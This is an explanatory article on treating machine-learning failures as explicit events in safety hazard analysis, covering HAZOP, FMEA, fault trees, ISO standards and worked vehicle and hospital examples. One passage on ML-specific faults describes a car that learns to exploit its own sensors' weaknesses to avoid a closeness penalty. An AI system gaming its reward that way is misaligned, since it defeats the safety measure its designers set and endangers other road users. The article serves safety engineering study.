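# Modelling machine-learning failures explicitly in system hazard analysis

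## Hazard analysis and the machine-learning component

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out, before an accident, how a whole system could hurt someone. The methods were developed for missiles, reactors, chemical plants and aircraft, where engineers mostly looked for worn-out parts, human error and mistakes in hand-written software. Many newer systems also contain a machine-learning (ML) component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A standard example is a program that picks out pedestrians in camera images. Such a component can give wrong answers on some inputs even when nothing in it has broken. Engineers can test it separately and report how often it is right, or they can include its wrong answers in the hazard analysis as events with causes, probabilities and consequences. The second approach is called explicit failure representation below.

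A fictional example, with invented figures, illustrates the difference. A small driverless shuttle carries passengers around a hospital site and must brake for pedestrians. Several times a second, a learned detector draws a box around each pedestrian it finds in the camera image. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, reports any solid object ahead without identifying it. The braking controller, which is ordinary software, stops the shuttle when either the detector or the lidar reports something in the path.

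Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that closely resembles the shuttle and runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the whole safety argument for its learned pedestrian detector. Unlike the shuttle, SMIRK pairs its camera with a radar instead of a lidar, and it has a human driver.

### Harm, hazard, risk and failure

*System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, starts with the everyday meaning of safety, freedom from harm, and then turns to the definitions in MIL-STD-882E, a US Department of Defense standard. The standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning a death, an injury, an illness, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. The FAA (2000), the American aviation regulator, adds in its safety handbook that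 a hazard is not an accident.

For the shuttle, the harm is hitting a person. The hazard is the state just before, when the shuttle is driving towards a person it has not detected. The hazard exists even if the person steps back onto the kerb and is not hit.

A failure occurs at the level of a component. As a working definition, which leaves some hard cases, an ML failure is an output of the ML component, or a run of outputs, that does not meet the system's needs in that situation. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the shuttle's path but the lidar detects her in time, there has been a failure but no hazard. There can also be a hazard when every component works as its designers intended. On wet leaves, for example, the shuttle may need more distance to stop than they assumed, and so can be bearing down on someone without any component having failed.

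### The order of work

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists eight steps in a safety assessment, from hazard analysis through design and testing to monitoring and certification. Four pieces of work are the most important.

Engineers begin by identifying the hazards. Borg and colleagues found two for SMIRK, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high but noted that the driver could still brake. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. Those ratings would be wrong for the shuttle, which has no driver to step in when the system misses someone.

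Next, the engineers trace the causes of each hazard by asking what would have to go wrong, alone or in combination, for it to arise. From the causes and the tolerable level of risk, they derive requirements. For example, the shuttle might have to start braking within half a second whenever a pedestrian enters its path less than 25 metres ahead. Finally, they collect evidence that the system meets its requirements, usually through tests, inspections and analysis. They often present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that supports each safety claim with stated evidence. An accuracy figure for the detector is part of this evidence, so there has to be a requirement that it supports.

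### Four tools for tracing causes

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting in which a team divides the system into parts and applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" or "reverse", to what each part should do. The method comes from the process industries, where the guide words were applied to things like flow and pressure. For the shuttle function "report pedestrians in the path", "no" means that the detector fails to report a pedestrian, "late" means that it reports one too late for the shuttle to stop, and "more" means that it reports one who does not exist.

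Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's parts. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe it in seven steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Analysts list the functions of a part and the ways each can go wrong (the failure modes). They then score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the chance of detection, each from 1 to 10, multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number", and decide what to fix first. A failure that is hard to detect usually gets a high detection score. "Detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing" might score 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 6 for detection, giving a risk priority number of 216. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies FMEA to a recogniser that reads a 60 km/h speed-limit sign as 120.

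In a fault tree, the analyst works in the other direction, from the hazard at the top down to the events that could cause it. The analyst joins events with an AND gate if all of them must occur, or an OR gate if any one is enough. In the shuttle, "no braking for a pedestrian" has an AND gate over "detector misses her" and "lidar misses her", because either sensor alone can trigger the brakes. In SMIRK, the camera image goes to the detector only after the radar has picked something up, so a miss by either one prevents braking and the two misses are joined by an OR gate. A detector with the same accuracy therefore contributes quite differently to the two hazards.

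Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to IEEE's overview *Fault Tree Analysis*. NASA was more hesitant to use it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result put NASA off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods in the meantime. In the handbook's account, a fault tree can include human and software errors as well as hardware failures.

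A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. According to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), the technique was first used in decision support and diagnostics, and later in safety work. It is useful because an analyst can enter new evidence and recalculate the probabilities. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, and fog is present 5% of the time. The chance of a miss is about 2% when the weather is unknown, and rises to 20% once a sensor confirms fog.

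### How engineers normally test an ML component

Ordinary software has a written specification, and testers check the program against it. For a learned component, as the National Academies point out, the training examples take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Errors arise because the data leave some operating conditions uncovered, training favours common cases over rare ones, and the people who label the images make mistakes. The component may also rely on a coincidental pattern in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Some errors occur because the input is hard for anyone to interpret, such as an image of a distant figure in rain.

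Testers measure how often the detector is wrong by running it on images that were kept out of training and marked with the correct answers, then counting its errors. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, so finding 980 out of 1,000 is a recall of 98%. False alarms are reports of pedestrians who are not there. Testers often count these per image because there is no sensible way to count the empty patches of road where the detector correctly reported nothing.

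In SMIRK's component test, which shows the procedure at full scale, engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. Recall was 99.86% for pedestrians within 80 metres. The model also produced 330 false detections in 158,066 images, a rate of 0.21%, when the requirement allowed 0.1%. Borg and colleagues had foreseen a remedy, a further learned component that rejects images unlike the training data. With this component switched on, false detections fell to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. Despite the extra misses, the combination met every requirement. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms on the road, which the counts do not measure.

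All of this is component-level testing, in which the ML component runs alone on recorded inputs and the detector's output does not affect the next image. In a system-level test, the detector's output goes to the controller, which may or may not brake, and the vehicle's new position and speed determine what the camera records next. Testers then score distances, braking times and collisions.

Borg and colleagues also tested SMIRK in 38 simulated scenarios. They chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and clothing, and 13 with cones, spheres and other objects from 324 combinations. The selection covered every pair of conditions at least once. SMIRK never braked for an object. It began braking for every pedestrian at the first possible image, but two of the 25 runs still ended in a collision. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 metres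 away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left almost no time to slow down.

### Two places for the detector's errors

One way to model the shuttle's safety is to treat the detector as a black box. The fault tree covers the brakes, lidar, wiring and power supply, and assumes that the detector works as specified. A separate test report gives the detector's recall and false-alarm rate. If these figures look good enough, the engineers accept the detector without further analysis.

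This is understandable, because civil aviation has long handled ordinary software in a similar way, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Engineers set a maximum permitted probability of failure for hardware but not for software. Instead, developers follow a stricter process the worse the consequences of a software error would be, and engineers leave conventional software errors out of the fault tree. Someone trained in that tradition would naturally treat a learned detector as software.

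In the other treatment, the detector's failures are events inside the fault tree. For example, the detector may miss a pedestrian in the path for so long that braking comes too late, or it may report a pedestrian who is not there. Each event has causes below it, such as low sun or fog. Some causes can lie in how the component was developed. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes fault trees that trace a hazard down to a shortage of pedestrian examples in the data. Gates above each event connect it to a hazard, and ideally each event has a probability.

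Pai models machine-learning failures explicitly for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. His tree contains an event for a malfunction of the learned sign detection, which splits into a false confirmation of a sign and a failure to confirm a real one. He says that including this event departs from conventional practice. The safety assessment allows a failure to confirm at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations, and Pai uses this limit to work out the recall the detector needs, whereas a test report alone would give only the recall it achieved. The system examines twelve images and confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. Pai calculates that a recall of 0.9 per image is sufficient, provided that errors in successive images are independent.

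### The argument in four premises

The case for treating ML failures this way rests on four claims.

1. Engineers can define ML failures. For a given component in a given system, they can say which outputs count as failures and sort them into distinguishable modes.

2. Engineers can link those failures to hazards. There has to be a traceable path from the detector's output, through the controller, the other sensors and the brakes, to a dangerous state of the whole vehicle. *The missing link* (2021) offers an example: for a car approaching a stopped one, the shortest dangerous interruption in braking came out at 0.48 seconds, which translates into a run of missed detections of a certain length. Some critics doubt that the older tools are up to the job, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that FMEA aims at defects in components and leaves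 the behaviour of the system out of scope.

3. The link shows something that component tests do not. If a good test report already told engineers everything they needed for a safety decision, the extra modelling would be paperwork.

4. Engineers can get the necessary numbers. A tree with probabilities on it needs an error rate for the conditions in which the shuttle will actually drive, and some idea of how often the detector and the lidar fail together.

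Some of the premises matter more than others. An engineer must be able to say what counts as a failure before drawing a fault tree, but can draw one without trustworthy probabilities and still use it to look for single events that are enough to cause the top event.

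## What counts as a failure of an ML component

An engineer needs a rule for deciding which outputs count as misses before she can add "detector misses a pedestrian" to a fault tree. The rule is easy to write for a brake valve because its designers specified what it should do, but a pedestrian detector has no comparable specification. Most doubts about the first premise arise from this lack of a specification.

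### Fault, error, failure

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses the classical account of how systems go wrong, in which a fault leads to an error and the error leads to a failure. It takes this account from a dependability model by Avizienis and colleagues. A fault is a defect, such as a cracked solder joint in the shuttle's brake controller. A fault can cause an error, which is an incorrect system state, such as a stored brake pressure of zero. If nothing corrects the error, the result is a failure, in this case that the shuttle does not brake. Engineers can break the chain by removing the cause of the fault or by stopping the fault from producing a dangerous error.

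Documents use "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, March 2023) uses a software vocabulary in which the error can come first, as a human mistake, and the fault is the resulting defect in the program. In both versions, the chain ends in a failure to do something required.

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a woman behind a large umbrella. The engineers check the processor, the memory and the code, and find that everything worked. When they run the same image again, the detector misses her again. They could call the training data faulty because it had too few umbrellas, but nobody can say how many would have been enough.

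In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) made an early attempt to separate ML-specific faults from ordinary software faults in cars. They argued that some faults only look specific to ML. If a connection in a neural network changes at random while the car is driving, for example, the defect is an ordinary one in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to ML because hand-written programs have no such parts. For systems that learn by trial and error, they added faults in the reward function. A car penalised for driving too close to others might learn to exploit weaknesses in its own sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is.

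They saw nothing new in the failure modes, however, because an ML fault can only raise the error rate, and the result is an incorrect output for some input, which is how most software fails. This is a fair reason to apply existing failure analysis to ML components. But the list of failure modes is too short, because "incorrect output" covers both a missed pedestrian and ghost braking, which SMIRK's developers had to rate separately.

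### Working without a full specification

Salay and colleagues describe a harder problem with the specification of ML components. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, is based on the assumption that engineers specify each component's behaviour completely and check every refinement against that specification. A training set cannot replace the specification because it is always incomplete. Training is not a check either, because it fits the model to the same examples that stand in for the specification.

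They also took up a suggestion by Spanfelner and colleagues that recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify. Rules capture such human categories only in part, and people need examples for the rest. The shuttle has to recognise a child on a scooter, a man in a wheelchair and someone lying in the road, but a definition that covers them will leave out someone else. If the function can't be specified, learning from examples may be the only way to build it.

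An engineer can still recognise many failures with a partial specification. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which can rule out some false alarms. They also point out that the top-level requirement, to identify the pedestrians the car should avoid harming, can be complete and traceable to hazards even when the details are not.

Burton makes the partial specification formal. The engineer does not list the correct output for every input. She writes a contract:

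*for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) must hold*

Here A stands for assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) for the ML system's output on input i, and G for what the system guarantees about that output. To make "detect a pedestrian in the road" a usable guarantee, the engineer must decide what characterises a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the detector must find one, and how many consecutive misclassifications the vehicle can tolerate. A failure is any case in which A holds but G does not.

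Nobody can prove such a contract for all inputs, so Burton requires only that G hold with at least a set probability when A holds, weighting each input by how often it occurs in use. "Probability of failure" is therefore meaningful even for a network that always returns the same answer to the same image, because the randomness comes from what appears in front of the camera.

Khlaaf objects to treating ML failures like the failures of worn-out parts. Software fails systematically, from causes that only a change of design or similar can remove, and methods built for random hardware failures are poor at finding such causes. Burton's weighting does not contradict her. It describes how often a systematic weakness will appear, if the weights are known, but the weakness still has to be found.

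### How the standards divide the problem

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. The case of the missed woman with the umbrella fits this definition badly, since nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense. A second standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such cases under "safety of the intended functionality". It defines a hazard as ISO 26262 does, but replaces "malfunctioning behaviour" with "hazardous behaviour". Salay and colleagues had already asked for a broader definition in 2017, though they were concerned with harm from the way drivers and automation interact.

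ISO 21448 deals with two kinds of weakness. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for. For example, an incomplete rule about following distance lets a cruise control drive too close to the car in front. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a specific feature of the situation, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The low accuracy of perception is the performance insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition.

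For the shuttle, the performance insufficiency is the detector's weakness with partly hidden people, and the umbrella creates the triggering condition. ISO calls the result at the component's boundary, here the missing box, an output insufficiency. The engineers do not have to find a broken part. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults, but handles them separately because they need different countermeasures.

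Under this definition, a limitation counts as a performance insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established that it does, ISO calls it a "potential" insufficiency. The first premise therefore depends on the second, because engineers can't settle what a failure is before asking about hazards. They can collect candidate failures from the component alone, but they need a model of the vehicle to confirm them.

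In December 2024 ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address an AI system's malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address its functional insufficiencies. It also covers some components that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned estimator of battery charge, therefore starts by identifying which parts of the system remain under ISO 26262 alone.

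In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) find it useful that the specification defines an AI model as one that draws inferences or predictions from data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition includes a trained network but excludes a program that only follows fixed rules, whereas the EU AI Act's broader definition can include both. They are more critical of the separation between AI and everything else. They argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world in which the vehicle drives, where a hand-written detector would also encounter umbrellas that its developers had not thought of. They consider the sufficiency of the data and the opacity of the model to be among the issues specific to ML.

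ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard analysis itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification relies on someone having already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody can assume this has been done for cars that drive themselves with a person on standby.

The wording may change, because ISO has marked both documents for revision. It moved ISO 21448 to stage 90.92 (to be revised) in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 to the same stage in February 2026.

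### From training data to an unsafe action

Burton's causal model specifies the part of the chain that the umbrella case left vague. It starts with causes in development, which may be in the training data or the ML model's architecture. His examples include distribution shift, a difference between the data in training and in use, and ignorance about what the system will encounter. For the shuttle, the cause is that hardly anyone in the training images carried an umbrella.

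Such a cause leaves an insufficiency in the trained model. Here, the detector has not learned to generalise to people whose head and shoulders are hidden. The insufficiency can go unnoticed through months of dry weather, until a triggering condition, the woman with her umbrella, causes the model to produce an erroneous output.

Most designs include a post-processing step between the model and the rest of the vehicle. This step may suppress outputs for inputs that look unlike the training data, compare the model's output with a second calculation, or check whether the output is plausible. Burton counts a model's error as a safety-related failure only when this step does not compensate for it sufficiently, so that the error can lead to an unsafe action. He excludes errors caused by faults in the hardware or software that runs the model, which existing functional-safety methods cover.

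Whether a component has failed therefore depends on where the engineer draws its boundary. If the boundary encloses only the network, every miss counts as a failure, but many misses no longer count if it also includes the post-processing that corrects them. Some systems leave hardly any boundary to draw. Salay and colleagues discuss networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, where no separate pedestrian detector exists and any internal structure engineers find may change after retraining. Engineers can then define failures of steering but not of detection, and Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 should not encourage this design.

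Tracing errors to their causes is useful because identical errors can need different remedies. In Burton's worked table for a pedestrian detector, one kind of false alarm comes from coincidental patterns in the training data, which developers can address by working on the training set. Another comes from distribution shift, for which the table gives no remedy during development, only a check for unfamiliar inputs during operation. Misses are harder to catch afterwards than false alarms. A plausibility check can reject a reported pedestrian who moves impossibly fast, but a miss leaves nothing to examine, so the system needs another source, such as radar. Burton concludes that developers may do better to accept scattered false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

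The table is an illustration, and Burton gives no measurements to support it. He also admits that the models' opacity can limit the causal analysis. An engineer who attributes the miss to too few umbrellas in the training data is offering a hypothesis, which she could test by adding examples with umbrellas and retraining.

### Four properties that do not imply one another

Discussions of ML safety often conflate four things: an output that disagrees with the correct answer, an input unlike the training data, a low confidence score, and an error that creates a hazard. The invented shuttle cases below each have only one of these properties, which shows that none of the four implies another.

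| Situation | Wrong output | Unfamiliar input | Low confidence | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector confidently reports a person on a poster well away from the path. Similar posters were common in training. | yes | no | no | no |
| A man on stilts crosses. Training included nobody like him, but the detector finds him with a high score and the shuttle stops. | no | yes | no | no |
| The detector finds a distant pedestrian at dusk, a common scene in training, with a score just above the reporting threshold. The shuttle stops. | no | no | yes | no |
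| The detector boxes a pedestrian correctly and confidently in daylight. An overloaded processor delivers the box too late, while mud covers the lidar. | no | no | no | yes |

In the last case, the output is an error by the standard of what the shuttle needed, although a tester who compares boxes with labelled images would mark it as correct. It counts as an ML failure under the working definition if the engineer includes delivery time in the component's requirements.

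Borg and colleagues' results for SMIRK show why unfamiliar inputs should not be confused with wrong outputs. Their filter for unfamiliar images rejected about nine correct pedestrian detections for each false alarm it prevented. Developers may still want such a filter, but they cannot treat its rejections as a count of errors.

Burton asks that confidence scores match reality, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Even then, about one in five of those detections is wrong, and the score can't be used to tell which. Many networks don't meet this requirement, and Burton lists unreliable confidence as an insufficiency in its own right. A missed pedestrian usually has no score, because the detector scores only the boxes it reports.

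### Hard cases for the definition

Under the working definition, whether an output counts as a failure depends on what the system needs from it. Suppose a sign recogniser reads a school-zone sign with a 30 km/h limit as an ordinary 30 km/h sign. A component test records the wrong class, but the speed controller uses only the number, so in this vehicle the mistake is harmless and is not a failure. If the manufacturer later adds a function that watches more closely for children near schools, the same output becomes a failure even though the network is unchanged. ISO's label of a "potential" insufficiency fits this mistake well because it keeps a record of an error that a later design might turn into a hazard.

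The shuttle has half a second to start braking. If the detector processes ten images a second and one detection is enough to trigger the brakes, a single missed image delays braking by a tenth of a second and the requirement still holds. Five misses in a row use up the whole half second. Burton therefore states his example criterion for sequences: within any run of N images, the detector must find each pedestrian in the critical range often and accurately enough to avoid a collision. Ordinary recall figures do not show how often misses come in runs.

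The definition is harder to apply when two errors cancel out. For example, the detector might miss a pedestrian but mistake a bollard two metres behind her for a person, so that the shuttle still stops in time. Read literally, the definition does not count this as a failure, because the detector's output made the shuttle brake when it needed to. That seems wrong. The bollard was there by luck, and the same pedestrian will cross elsewhere without it. If the developers then retrain the detector to ignore bollards, it will still miss the pedestrian, and the shuttle will no longer brake for the bollard. It is better to judge outputs against the stated requirement, here a box at the pedestrian's position, than by what happened afterwards. By that standard, the detector failed, although no hazard followed.

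### A component with no fixed job

In all of these cases, the system and its needs are known, but for a general-purpose language model they may not be. Suppose the hospital puts one in the shuttle to talk to passengers, who ask it for directions, medical advice and a faster route. Someone has to decide what the model is there to do before anyone can say which of its sentences are failures.

Khlaaf sees two limitations in applying software-safety methods to AI systems. First, analysts struggle to determine a tolerable risk for each hazard, because the models can fail in new and unpredictable ways, and nobody can yet quantify these failures as engineers do for control systems. Second, many techniques for building confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to ML models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what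 it learns. She adds that developers of general-purpose models define no operating conditions, so the models have too many possible uses, and therefore too many risks, for an overall assessment to be tractable.

Her remedy is to borrow the operational design domain from automated driving and define one for each application. Assessors describe the intended use under five headings: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise (for example, through the data, the model or the interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. They then check the combinations for hazards. In one of her sample entries, a skin-cancer classifier is used on a non-white patient. The hazard is poor representation in the training data, and a potential effect is a missed cancer. She compares this application-specific approach with aviation, where regulators certify a particular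 aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

Specifying the application restores the situation and needs that a definition of failure requires, but each use then needs a new assessment. It does not provide the likelihood of each hazard, which Khlaaf places outside the scope of her paper. Even when the application is specified as vehicles, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models. It concentrates on whether the model's behaviour matches human values and whether its answers arrive in time.

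Engineers can also limit what the component can do. Salay and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an ML component might choose only among behaviours already known to be safe. If the shuttle's language model can only pick one of eight stops from a spoken request, a wrong stop is a failure that an engineer can define, count and put in a fault tree. Engineers still can't define failure this way for free-form medical advice to a passenger.

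## Entering ML failures in HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees

Once engineers have decided which detector outputs count as failures, they still have to connect those failures to something dangerous the shuttle could do. This connection is the second premise of the argument, and most of the work on it needs no probabilities. They list the ways the component can fail, work out how each would affect the vehicle, and record causes and countermeasures. HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees all provide a form for this, but their inventors did not have components that learn from data in mind, so several groups have adapted the forms.

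### HAZOP on three levels

A HAZOP team divides the system into parts, called nodes, and applies guide words to what each node does. The guide word "no", for example, gives the deviation "no detection". For each deviation, the team records possible hazards, causes and countermeasures. A pedestrian detector can be a single node, but the analysis then cannot go further than an entry such as "misclassification". The causes of a misclassification are in the labelling of the images or the design of the network, and neither appears on a diagram of the vehicle.

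*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adds nodes for machine learning to HAZOP. Its method, HILLS, splits the system into three levels and runs a HAZOP on each. The system level contains the user, the hardware and the data links. The ML-lifecycle level contains the steps in building the component, such as collecting and labelling data, choosing the training settings and deploying the model. At the inner-ML level, the nodes are single layers if the network has no more than five, and blocks of layers if it has more.

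They demonstrate HILLS on an underwater robot that must find and enter a dock without help. Camera images go to YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, and a path planner uses the positions it reports. At the system level, the team applies the guide word "no" to the data flowing from the camera to the network. If the images stop for a moment, the robot takes no action and the current pushes it along an erratic path. The table lists three countermeasures: a second guidance system that uses sound, a route planned in advance, and a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain.

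One level down, applying "wrong" to labelling gives "wrong label", where people mislabel some images and the model becomes less accurate. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because this level involves no hardware, so the error can't lead directly to an accident. Their countermeasures are a sanity check on the labels and a minimum reliability for objects that matter to safety. Inside the network, "wrong extracting" covers cases such as an unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image and may discard information that later layers need.

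Some of the old guide words needed new meanings. "Less" and "more" now refer to quantities of data instead of water or additive, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (some of the data can't be labelled). For the shuttle, "incapable" would prompt the team to ask what the labellers did with people half hidden behind parked ambulances, a question the traditional words would be unlikely to raise.

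The separate levels in HILLS also prevent a common confusion between a component's failures and failures in its development. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a contribution to a mailing-list discussion of a published taxonomy of ML failures, Pai (2019) noted that many entries were failures of the component, while others were failures in the development process and so potential causes of the component's failures. HILLS puts a labelling mistake and a missed object on different levels, and the team has to explain how the first leads to the second.

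HILLS is also weakest here. It assumes that a shared guide word suggests a causal link between levels, so "no localisation" on one level should make the team think of "no action" on another. This works only if the analysts chose the same word both times, and Qi and colleagues concede that the choice is quite subjective. They also sketch a Bayesian network for linking the levels, but its probabilities are only illustrative, and they call its practical use an open challenge. The entries can also be vague. "Wrong label leads to low prediction accuracy" doesn't specify whether the robot overlooks an obstacle or reports one that isn't there. For the shuttle, those errors lead to different hazards, and the entry doesn't identify either one.

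The published case shows that a team can fill in the tables. It includes no comparison with an ordinary HAZOP of the same robot, so it can't show that the extra levels catch more hazards.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) stays closer to the original method. It uses SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer-based systems, in which analysts apply the guide words to the information that passes between components. The adapted guide words refer to the robot's services to the person it supports, including sensing and decision-making. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on how creatively the analysts apply the guide words.

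### FMEA in a hospital

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) works through an FMEA for an AI system that helps to read medical scans. In the example, a patient has a PET/CT scan, the AI system marks suspected tumours, and physicians interpret the result and choose the treatment. The paper follows a method that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine developed for radiotherapy. A clinic maps the whole process, scores the failures of each step, draws a fault tree, and adds quality measures until the remaining risk is acceptable.

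An occurrence of 1 means that the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. Staff almost always notice a failure with a detection score of 1, but notice one with a score of 10 at most 20% of the time. These are five of the rows:

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust AI model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
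| Human error in interpreting the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Improper input to the AI model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Miscommunication about the treatment decision | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Hardware failure in the AI system | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The 240 is based on assumptions rather than measurements. Mercolli and colleagues assume that the clinic knows nothing about the model's robustness and must therefore treat it as unreliable. They set the occurrence at only 3 because they expect no deliberate attacks or unsuitable input. The severity is high because an overlooked tumour can lead to the wrong treatment, and the detection score is 10 because the error might go unnoticed. A clinic that trusts the manufacturer's certification, or can test the model itself, may enter a lower occurrence.

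The clinic uses the number to decide where to look first and the fault tree to help decide what to do. A wrong prescription requires both a faulty AI output and physicians who fail to notice it, so an AND gate joins the two events. The clinic can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model, by training physicians, requiring a second signature and allowing enough time for each scan. In the next round, it lowers the detection score. A reduction from 10 to 2, for example, would bring the product down to 48.

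The reduction is justified only if the physicians catch the errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) identifies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output, as one of the conditions that influence whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure. A physician who looks only where the AI system has put a mark will not find a tumour it missed, and the AND gate then offers much less protection than it seems to.

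### Why the multiplication is disputed

Mercolli and colleagues themselves ask whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful. The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the differences between them. An occurrence score of 10 is ten times a score of 1 but stands for a frequency at least 500 times as high. A severity score of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad.

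For example, suppose the shuttle team uses three severity levels, numbered 5, 8 and 10. It gives a missed pedestrian an occurrence of 3, a severity of 8 and a detection of 4, for a product of 96. Ghost braking gets 5, 5 and 4, for a product of 100, so the team deals with it first. The team could just as well have numbered the middle severity level 9. The missed pedestrian would then have scored 108 and come first, with no change in the team's judgement of either failure.

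The products are also unevenly spread. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and very different failures can have the same product.

Some rankings in the hospital table hold despite this criticism. The non-robust model scores higher than the hardware failure on all three scales, so it ranks above it however the team numbers the levels. The model's ranking above human error is less secure. Human error has a higher severity score and a lower detection score than the model, and it has half the model's priority only because the scores are multiplied. An engineer can use the product of the scores to draw up an agenda, but should look at the separate scores before using it to choose between two remedies.

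The scores are also rough. The hospital table lists "faulty AI output" again as a cause of misinterpretation, with an occurrence of 6, but none of the three causes of a faulty output in the AI step has an occurrence above 3. Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective because reliable data are often missing.

Software may help with the labour of FMEA, but scoring remains unresolved. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models can suggest failure modes, causes and effects, but they estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, and people have to check the results. However, it credits other machine-learning techniques with making the scores less subjective.

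*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* extends FMEA to AI agents, which can fail in planning and action, and to groups of agents, which can fail in communication. It links each failure mode to causes, observable signals and controls. It also analyses label noise, unreliable confidence scores and gaps in governance together, so Pai's question about mixing failures with their causes applies to it too.

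The basic form of FMEA has one row per cause, which suits a search for individual weaknesses but not for combinations of them. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf objects mainly to using FMEA on its own. She says its users are meant to embed it in a wider framework that covers the system's behaviour. The hospital example does this to some extent, since it covers the whole clinical process and adds a fault tree. Such analyses may be rare in ordinary software development. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025) finds that developers of products with ML components seldom use FMEA or similar methods, partly because these methods take a lot of time and depend on experienced safety engineers.

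### Correct outputs that contribute to a hazard

Each row of an FMEA starts with a failure, but a learned component can also contribute to a hazard when its output is correct. An analyst who lists only failures will miss these cases. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) instead classifies hazardous outputs by two criteria. The first is whether the developers had reason to expect the behaviour from the requirements and from validating the model. The second is whether the output is accurate, meaning close enough to the true or optimal answer. Combining the two criteria gives four hazard contribution modes.

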